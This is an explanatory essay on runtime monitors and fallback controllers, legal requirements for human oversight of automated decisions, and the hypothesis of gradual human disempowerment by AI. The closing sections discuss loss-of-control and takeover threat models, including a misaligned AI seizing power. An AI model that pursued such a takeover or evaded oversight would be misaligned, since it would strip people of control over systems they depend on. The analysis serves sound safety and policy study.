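Engineers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can still limit what it does while it runs. In the Simplex design, a monitor watches the system, and a switching rule transfers control to a simple fallback controller when necessary. Engineers verify the fallback in advance, which is feasible because it does so little. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. In a car, for example, the learned controller may drive much better than the fallback, but it keeps control only while the fallback could still bring the car to safety.

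Take a car moving at 20 metres a second, with a fallback that simply brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the braking rate, so the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres. The monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every half-second, and at constant speed the car covers 10 metres between checks. If a check finds an obstacle 50 metres ahead, the car can continue until the next check, when it will have exactly the 40 metres it needs. At 49 metres, waiting would leave only 39, so the fallback must take over at once. The learned controller may therefore continue only if

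distance ≥ 0.5v + v²/2a,

which at this speed is 50 metres.

The rule works however opaque the learned controller is, but it has to allow for the worst thing the controller could do before the next check. If the controller could accelerate the car at 2 metres per second squared, the car might reach 21 metres per second by then, and the limit would have to be just over 54 metres.

A better fallback gives the learned controller more freedom. With brakes that decelerate at 8 metres per second squared, the limit falls from 50 metres to 35. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues apply this idea to mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). They calculate the region of states from which a fallback can certainly recover, adjust it to the circumstances while the robot runs, and switch between several fallbacks to enlarge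 it. In their tests, the system remained safe despite deliberately introduced faults.

A very cautious fallback can make a vehicle hard to use. One earlier design for self-driving cars could respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping completely, which reduced performance substantially even when the learned system was working properly. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the monitor instead sends the violated limit to the learned system, which can then propose another action, perhaps a path around the obstacle. The fallback takes over only if the new proposal also fails the check. The safety proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action, that the car starts in a recoverable state, and that from every recoverable state the fallback has an action that leads to another recoverable state.

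### Shielding each action

Reinforcement learning is dangerous outside a simulator because the controller learns partly from its mistakes. Shielding applies the switching rule to each action. Before the controller chooses, a program called a shield removes the options that carry too much risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) pointed out that a shield doesn't depend on how the controller works inside, but the shield's designers need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

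*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much reward is lost to shielding in several simulated tasks. In one of them, the controller picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other offers a higher reward, but at every step the controller may slip into an unsafe state. Without a shield, the controller earned an average reward of 9.57, and 40.1 per cent of its journeys were unsafe. Adding a shield cut unsafe journeys to 0.0 per cent but reduced the average reward by almost half, to 5.12.

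A slip risk of half a per cent per step would make about 39 per cent of 100-step journeys unsafe (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The researchers' shield checked 100 steps ahead, because one that checked a single step ahead and allowed a 5 per cent risk would have let the controller take the dangerous road.

Shielding doesn't always reduce performance this much. In the 2017 experiments, the shielded controllers did at least as well as the others, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its shield still allowed near-optimal performance in four benchmarks. The two-road task was designed to reward risk-taking, and tasks like this encourage an unshielded controller to keep taking risks. A good score also isn't evidence of safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an unshielded controller that learned to reach its goal reasonably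 well but kept slipping into simulated lava throughout training.

The reward lost to shielding also depends on how well the shield's designers know the risks. In a task with checkpoints near a gravity well, a controller whose shield had the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86, and 4.5 per cent of its runs were unsafe. With a cautious shield that had to estimate the probabilities from experience, unsafe runs fell to 0.0 per cent, but the reward fell to −2.56. Such a shield blocks actions that are merely unfamiliar as well as dangerous ones.

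### Where the guarantees stop

All these limits rely on measurements. Bansal and colleagues use a laser scanner that is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x only if the obstacle is at least kx + b high. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The scanner is then certain to detect a box 0.4 metres high only within 30 metres. Under the braking rule, the car is certain to stop in time only at speeds up to 15 metres a second, where it needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres to stop. At 20 metres a second it may hit the box even though the rule and the brakes work as designed. A false reading can also make a safety function cause an accident, as it did when MCAS pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX.

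The engineers' model of the world may be wrong as well. On a wet road the same car might brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared. If the fallback starts 40 metres from the obstacle, the car will hit it at about 14 metres a second (the square root of 400 − 200). Engineers can add a rule for wet roads once they think of it, but Sharma and Pursiainen argue that nobody can anticipate some crises in critical infrastructure, even with more advanced technology.

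A proof about one system may also fail when that system interacts with others. Suppose another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed, with equally good brakes and a driver who takes one second to react. When the fallback stops the first car in 40 metres, the second needs 60 and runs into it. The first car avoids the obstacle ahead, which is all the engineers had proved. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a small fault in infrastructure can spread far beyond its origin, often through electricity or communications networks, because so many other systems depend on them.

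Some systems have no safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot stop the way a car can, and a power grid has to keep supplying its customers. In a welfare office, suspending payments while the software is down leaves people without money, and paying every claim means paying some people who are not entitled. Somebody has to choose which harm to accept before engineers can design a fallback.

The hardest goals to enforce are those that nobody can state exactly. Even "maintain a safe distance", as Zheng and colleagues note, has no precise meaning until someone specifies the conditions and the uncertainty. Medical need is even harder to define. In the invented cost model under which Ann got a nurse but Beth didn't, each extra chronic condition adds $1,000 to the prediction. One line of algebra proves that, between two patients with the same past spending, the one with more conditions always scores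 higher. The proof covers every possible patient, but Beth still gets no nurse even though she is as ill as Ann.

Narrow proofs can still help an applicant. A bank could prove that a higher income never raises her risk score if nothing else changes, which would rule out a model that penalises a small pay rise. It could not prove in the same way that its false positive rates are equal across groups, because those rates depend on the model and also on who applies and who would have repaid.

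The same difficulty affects AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes run-time assurance and interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents, and reports that the supporting practices and evidence vary considerably in maturity. A company can easily block an agent's payments above 500 euros, but it would struggle to write a check that blocks every misleading message to a customer.

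### Fallbacks that nobody has practised

Many organisations name a person or a manual procedure as their fallback. If the car's fallback is a driver who needs four seconds to take over, the car travels another 80 metres before she brakes, and the limit rises from 50 metres to 130. If she needs eight seconds, it rises to 210 metres. Unless someone has measured how long she needs, the limit cannot be set and the switching rule cannot guarantee anything.

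An office faces the same problem with staffing. Suppose 40 caseworkers each decided 25 claims a day, and the agency kept only five of them after automating the work. If the software fails, 1,000 claims still arrive each day, but the five caseworkers can decide only 125. After ten working days, 8,750 claims are waiting. The backlog would be larger if the remaining staff worked more slowly than before or could not open the records without the software.

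Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulations, exercises and operator experience. They note that people handle complexity less well under stress, so staff who have only read about a procedure are likely to carry it out worse in a real emergency. The agency could switch the software off for a day, have staff decide that day's claims by hand, and record how long they take and how many they get wrong. It would need to repeat this regularly, because skills fade and people leave. If five caseworkers need eight days to clear one day's claims, the agency has to keep more caseworkers or prepare a simpler program to take over.

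## Legal duties to keep a person able to intervene

An agency that has automated its decisions on claims has little financial reason to keep paying people who can make them by hand. As of December 2026, several laws require organisations to keep someone able to intervene, at least in decisions that seriously affect individuals. The laws differ in which decisions they cover, who must act, what the person intervening must be able to do, and the consequences of a breach.

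| Law | Decisions covered | Who must act | What the person must be able to do | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Significant decisions made by software alone | The organisation that decides | Hear the individual and change the decision | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover; individuals can sue |
| AI Act Article 14 (EU, from December 2027 at the earliest) | Listed high-risk uses of AI | The developer and the organisation using the system | Understand, doubt, override and stop the system | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
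| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The organisation that decides | Reconsider the decision on request | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover; individuals can sue |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Important decisions that software materially influences | The developer and the business using the system | Review an adverse decision on request | Action by the state attorney general |
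| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | Significant decisions without human involvement | The business | Interpret the output, weigh other information and change the decision | Action by the privacy agency or attorney general |

### Decisions made by software alone

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

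A bank can therefore have an underwriter genuinely decide each application, in which case the ban does not apply. Or it can let the software decide, if one of the exceptions holds, and then it need only make an underwriter available to applicants who complain. The second arrangement is cheaper but protects fewer people, because many never appeal, as in Medicare Advantage.

Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, which seemed to leave a gap in the ban. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score because it had never seen how SCHUFA calculated it.

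The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Lenders there almost always refused applicants with a poor score. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet as well as from the phone company that turned her down. Whether Article 22 covers an agency depends on how strongly its customers rely on the score, and the court gave no figure for this. The same reasoning might apply to a hiring vendor whose customers reject everyone its model ranks low, but the SCHUFA case concerned only credit.

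### Uber's reviewers

Many companies can name an employee who looked at a decision before it took effect, but the litigation over Uber shows that courts expect more. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

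In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that three of the four decisions were still based solely on automated processing. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver in person before closing the account, and the court accepted that a human had really been involved in that decision.

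An interview gives a reviewer information that the software lacks, but it does not prove that the decision was right. The court was not asking how often Uber's team caught mistakes, though figures on overrides could have helped it judge whether the team was reviewing anything. If 5 per cent of fraud flags are wrong, the chance that 100 in a row are all correct is about 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰). A team that confirms all 100 is therefore probably missing errors, and a judge can see this without understanding the software.

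The court also ordered Uber to tell drivers which factors it had used and roughly how much each counted. That October a district court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers, and Uber had to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, according to ADCU, a drivers' union involved in the case.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority's deputy chair said a human should have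 reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling on the fine. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the company calls the amount disproportionate and says people now take part in these decisions. The authority says the violations have stopped, so the law may have changed Uber's practices, but nobody has published figures on how well its current reviewers perform.

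A newer lawsuit concerns decisions that are too frequent for anyone to review individually. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the foundation's claim, says that Uber's software breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention. The claimant's own experts preliminarily estimate that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing an average of 7,508 euros a year. If the court agrees that Article 22 covers such decisions, Uber will need to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it sets pay, because employees could not review every ride before passengers gave up waiting.

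Adding a reviewer can also deprive drivers of an explanation. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) points out that the Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A driver dismissed by an employee on an algorithm's advice would have no such right, even if the algorithm was crucial to the decision. Metikoš prefers the broader reading of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. The AI Act will partly fill this gap with a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems.

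### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate machines and medical devices. It covers systems that advise people as well as systems that decide alone, but not conventional software that only follows rules written by people. The Arkansas home-care formula, MCAS and Knight Capital's router would all fall outside it, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to a formula that decides how much care someone receives.

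Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
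- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles mean that the developer has to tell the loan officer where the model tends to fail, and the bank has to let her reverse a refusal.

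Article 14 especially targets risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore supposed to catch the errors those measures failed to prevent, which are likely to be the hard ones. A stop button is also of limited use for systems without a safe state, such as a power grid.

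The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently misses half of the false matches, together they miss a quarter, but they still miss half if the second accepts whatever the first decides. Uber also had two reviewers, but this did not persuade the Amsterdam court.

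### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk systems covers credit, hiring and much of healthcare. A model that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that only detects financial fraud is not. The list also includes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, or helps decide whom to promote or dismiss. In healthcare, it includes systems that decide who is eligible for public services, set health insurance premiums, or rank emergency patients. AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

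The list is narrower for infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a system is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and the government has designated its operator as critical. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

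The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* applies these draft guidelines to examples. Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while software that analyses traffic without triggering any changes is not. Self-driving cars and aircraft mostly come under their own safety laws, and the EU is supposed to add the Act's requirements to those laws later. Grid operators' demand forecasts are not high-risk, and neither are warnings that let an operator prevent a power cut. A learned controller that relieved overloaded power lines by itself would probably be high-risk because it would directly protect equipment, although the guidelines exclude systems that only optimise performance or cost.

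Two of the grid examples conflict. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but software that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not, because it only adds information to the operator's decision. Most operators would struggle to say which description fits their tool. Under the second example, having a human in charge can also exempt the software from the rules designed to equip that person to intervene. If the operator relies heavily on the alerts, a missed anomaly may cause the same damage under either description.

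### What the delay means

The Article 14 duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. A developer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

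According to McCann FitzGerald's briefing, written shortly before the Omnibus became law, a system already in use before 2 December 2027 will remain exempt after the delay ends unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 could use it for years without meeting Article 14. It would also have a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would improve the tool.

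Some duties already apply. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that developers and users of AI must take measures to develop their staff's understanding of it, and that national authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though some countries still had to set theirs up. Article 22 of the GDPR is unaffected.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the Omnibus, but because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the EU made cosmetic changes and bought itself time instead of fixing this. Her objection is compatible with the worry about exempt systems, since a postponed rule can be too burdensome for those it will cover and also come too late for people assessed using older systems.

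### Britain's permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, with effect from 5 February 2026. An organisation may now generally use software alone to make a significant decision about someone, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

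A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so a future government could widen or narrow the rule without a new Act.

British public bodies also have older duties, which apply even when an official makes the final decision. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the right question. Some lawyers argue that an official who relies on AI advice must therefore inquire into it, for example by asking what the system predicts, how often it is wrong and whether it suits the case. A welfare officer who sees only "high risk" and stops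 a payment would not have made that inquiry.

The Court of Appeal reached a similar result in 2020 on different grounds. South Wales Police had used facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer would not release the details needed to test it. The court accepted that the manufacturer might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to consider equality and had failed to meet it.

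The Tameside duty to inquire requires more of an official than the authority to override does, because she must learn something before she decides. But the duty is weak in practice. Judges usually intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. A claimant must also go to court quickly, normally within three months, and may not know by then that software was involved. The duty does not bind private banks or employers.

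### Colorado, California and the federal government

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, then postponed and narrowed it before it took effect. From 1 January 2027, the amended version will apply to software that materially influences important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Someone who receives an adverse decision will be able to correct wrong data and ask for human review, as far as is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant cannot sue under it if a company ignores them.

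Businesses must comply with California's privacy rules on significant decisions from the same date, but those rules cover less. They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must give notice, explain its use of the software on request, and let people opt out unless an exception applies. One exception is for businesses that offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Much banking and medical data is exempt because federal privacy laws cover it.

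The two states therefore treat the same loan officer differently. If she reads a model's score and usually follows it, Colorado's law can apply because the score influenced her, while California's rules do not apply if she meets the three conditions. California's approach gives companies a reason to employ competent reviewers, but also to describe weak ones as competent. Colorado's approach avoids that problem, but provides human review only after a refusal and only on request.

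A separate California law on health insurance, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Like the federal Medicare rule, it requires a professional's judgement on every such refusal, whether or not the patient complains.

No general federal law gives Americans a right to human review of automated decisions, and the federal government has opposed some of the states' efforts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and sought to withhold some federal funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. Only an act of Congress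 or a court ruling, not an executive order, could stop a state from enforcing its law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage other states from passing similar ones.

### Whether naming a person gives anyone control

All these laws assume that a decision is easier to control if a competent person can change it. Experiments support this only under certain conditions, mainly when reviewers have independent information and enough time. One critic in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

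Some laws can encourage ineffective human review. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the British rules and California's regulations, involving a human reviewer in a decision removes protections that the individual would otherwise have. If the reviewer catches few errors, the individual loses those protections and gains little in return.

The AI Act avoids this for the uses on its list, but its treatment of automation bias is weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that Article 14 requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but not to prevent it. This duty falls on the developer, although the bias arises in the organisation using the system, where managers set the workload and penalise mistaken overrides. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a regulator would need to know the right decision to prove that an officer relied too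 much on a score. When a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

A developer may not have the necessary information to pass on either. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a hiring system built around another company's language model. The developer of such a system is responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get technical details from the model's supplier. The recruiter then has to oversee a system that its own developer does not fully understand.

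The EU's data protection authorities say in guidelines cited by Metikoš that human involvement must be more than symbolic and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, has published a guideline on Article 14. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement to improve their monitoring, training and models.

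This guidance would have exposed the weakness of Uber's review, so it answers the objection that any signature would satisfy the legal duty. It helps less when a conscientious reviewer has authority and training but still cannot recognise a wrong output. An inspector could tick every item without learning how many errors the reviewer catches.

### Proof before deployment

Ben Green proposes that agencies should first show that their oversight works, which would mean measuring it. The AI Act already requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but for most listed uses the developer carries it out itself, and nothing requires a trial with the people who will oversee the system. The unfinished standards could change this. Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to the latest research on automation bias, and the standards could go further by defining "effectively overseen" as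 a measured result.

Suppose a standard required evidence, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that reviewers catch more than half of a system's errors. If they catch 70 per cent, a test with about 40 planted errors has an 80 per cent chance of showing that they meet the standard. If they catch only 55 per cent, the same chance requires about 600 planted errors. The test must also measure how often reviewers spoil correct outputs. If a system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a reviewer who catches half its errors adds as many errors as they remove when they spoil about 1 per cent of correct outputs. By the 3/n rule, 300 correct outputs with no mistaken overrides would be enough to rule out a higher rate.

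At five minutes each, those 340 cases take about 28 hours, which a national welfare agency could manage. But even a good reviewer who wrongly overturns only 0.5 per cent of correct outputs has a 78 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 300 cases, so she would need a longer test to show how good she is. A small employer could not easily run one, though a vendor could test reviewers from several customers together if their working conditions were similar.

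Reviewers may pay closer attention during a test that uses planted errors, especially if more than a tenth of the cases contain them. Planting the errors among ordinary cases during a pilot would give a more realistic result. The agency would have to repeat the test when the software, the workload or the staff changed. For decisions such as hiring, where the right answer is often unknown, testers could plant factual mistakes, such as a missing qualification. However, this would not measure how well recruiters correct poor judgements about people.

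Requiring proof before use could delay systems that help. The Colorado child protection tool appears to have reduced harm, but nobody could have proved this without using it. A regulator could instead allow a limited trial, like the one researchers ran in Colorado, and permit wider use only if the results were good. If the reviewers failed, the agency would have to redesign their work or acknowledge that the software was deciding alone. In the EU, the agency would then need a legal basis under Article 22 to let the software do this.

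## Whether many small handovers add up to a loss of control

Laws on human oversight deal with one system or one decision at a time. A bank, a hospital and a welfare office can each comply, and no regulator has to check how much people still decide across all three. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is about the overall share of decisions people make, which could shrink even if each handover made sense for the organisation making it.

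### The argument in five steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument at length, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give a shorter version that they call "erosion of control". Together they make the following case:

1. Handing a task to AI saves an organisation money or time.
2. Rival companies must do the same or lose business, and rival states must do the same or fall behind.
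3. People stop practising the work, and fewer people learn it.
4. Companies and governments depend less on people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have less reason to serve them.
5. People can no longer correct the whole, because their livelihoods depend on the systems they would have to switch off.

Both works describe the savings, the competition and the growing dependence. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People influence institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. A government that relies on skilled workers and willing soldiers has reasons to provide schools and avoid provoking its troops, even if it holds no elections. Kulveit and colleagues argue that we overlook this influence because we have never seen a society without it.

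"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that losses of human control in one area are likely to spread to others. For example, a company that earns more by replacing staff with AI can spend some of the gain on lobbying against limits on AI. In the paper's worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

### How this differs from a takeover or a collapse

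None of these steps requires an AI to disobey anyone. In a takeover, by contrast, an AI seizes power because it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people want. Hendrycks and colleagues treat that danger separately, as they do the deliberate release of a dangerous AI agent. Making every AI follow instructions would help prevent a takeover, but obedient systems could still replace people throughout the economy. The risks can also combine, since a misaligned AI that already runs equipment and spends money would need to seize less to take over.

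The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh described another danger in 2024. In her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms, such as security weaknesses and damaged political institutions, until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment does not require such an event and could happen in a stable, prosperous society.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the two as one risk and cites the 2010 flash crash as a precedent. The crash fits Kasirzadeh's hypothesis better. The market had become fragile over years, but people could still correct it.

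The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts published in February, also separates the gradual danger from the sudden one. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause this but were getting better at working autonomously. They disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. In a chapter on human autonomy, they cited early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias.

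The judgement about abilities is quickly becoming outdated. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that the software tasks leading systems complete half the time have doubled in length every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, they would have become about six to ten times as long between February and December.

### Savings and adoption

Using AI is far more common than handing decisions to it. The International AI Safety Report found that at least 700 million people used leading systems each week. In some countries over half the population used AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 per cent.

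*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "delegation" only for cases where a person bases an important decision on an AI's answer with little checking or thought. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a mortgage, for example, has not handed over the choice of mortgage. The paper finds that most studies measure willingness or self-reported use, so nobody yet knows how common such delegation is.

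Evidence from workplaces is also mixed. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much users have gained. In Anthropic's published chart of its own AI development, the highest level of automation, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0 per cent.

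These findings weaken the claim that a handover reliably saves money, but a company may still automate because it expects savings. If it discovers that there are none after it has dismissed the staff, returning the work to people will be expensive.

### When rivals have to follow

Competitive pressure depends on how thin profits are. On the earlier figures, a loan with a 5 per cent chance of default brings the bank an expected profit of 500 euros, so the bank can easily afford an officer's review if it costs 25 euros. But if competition has pushed the expected profit down to 20 euros, a bank that reviews every loan loses an average of 5 euros per loan, while a rival without reviewers can stay in business.

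A law that requires every bank to review loans removes this disadvantage. Borrowers or shareholders pay the 25 euros, and no bank can undercut the others by dropping the review. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to delay a loss of control at best. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that limit AI may fall behind those that do not.

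This objection is strong for armies and internationally traded goods, but weaker for local services. Arkansas would not have lost home-care recipients to another state by letting nurses set their hours of care, and Amsterdam's welfare office had no rival. Public agencies often automate because of tight budgets or a wish for consistency, and they can reverse the decision without being driven out of business.

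A careless handover can also lead to market losses, as it did at Knight Capital. But a company learns from such a mistake only if the company itself is harmed. When software wrongly refuses a loan to a creditworthy borrower, most of the harm falls on the borrower.

### Skills that people never acquire

Doctors who work with AI may become worse at working without it, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. Kulveit and colleagues add a problem that can begin before the AI works at all. If students and employers expect software to take over a profession, students choose another one and employers cut training places.

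Suppose a country admits 1,000 people a year to radiology training, which takes ten years. Expecting automation, it halves the intake for five years, then restores it when the software turns out worse than expected. The country will still end up 2,500 radiologists short. The shortage won't begin until ten years after the first cut, when few people remember the cause, and it will give hospitals more reason to rely on whatever software exists.

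The forecast that prompted the cut is therefore partly self-fulfilling. But the process is slow, and it is visible because governments and professional bodies count training places every year. A government that wants to preserve a profession can pay for more places than the market would provide, as many already do for soldiers and reservists.

### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

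The argument relies mostly on the claim about dependence, which has the least direct evidence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People have money to spend mainly because employers need their work.

Their milder scenario could easily be mistaken for success. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 300 units while labour's share falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Workers' total income rises by half, from 60 to 90, but the other 210 goes to the owners of capital, including AI, and businesses have more reason to cater to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people could be richer than ever but have less say over what the economy produces.

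They cite rentier states as evidence about governments. These states live on oil or similar income, need little tax from their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to the public. Norway is an exception. It had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and voters kept control of the money. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped create them, though Norway's government still needed people to work as teachers, judges and police, whom oil did not replace.

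Pensioners are another counterexample. Most no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only while officials and soldiers are willing to enforce the result. Officials and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but if AI systems did the policing and surveillance, a government that ignored an election would need far fewer people to cooperate. This part of the argument therefore depends more on who controls the security services than on how many loans or benefit claims software decides.

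Measures that protect people in one area may expose them in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people who have lost their jobs can still buy food, but they then depend for money on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would shift the problem from the economy to the state. People would still be better off than if they had neither wages nor payments, and the outcome would depend on how well courts and elections protected the payments.

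### Robodebt and SyRI

Two governments did reverse large handovers, which makes them useful tests of whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

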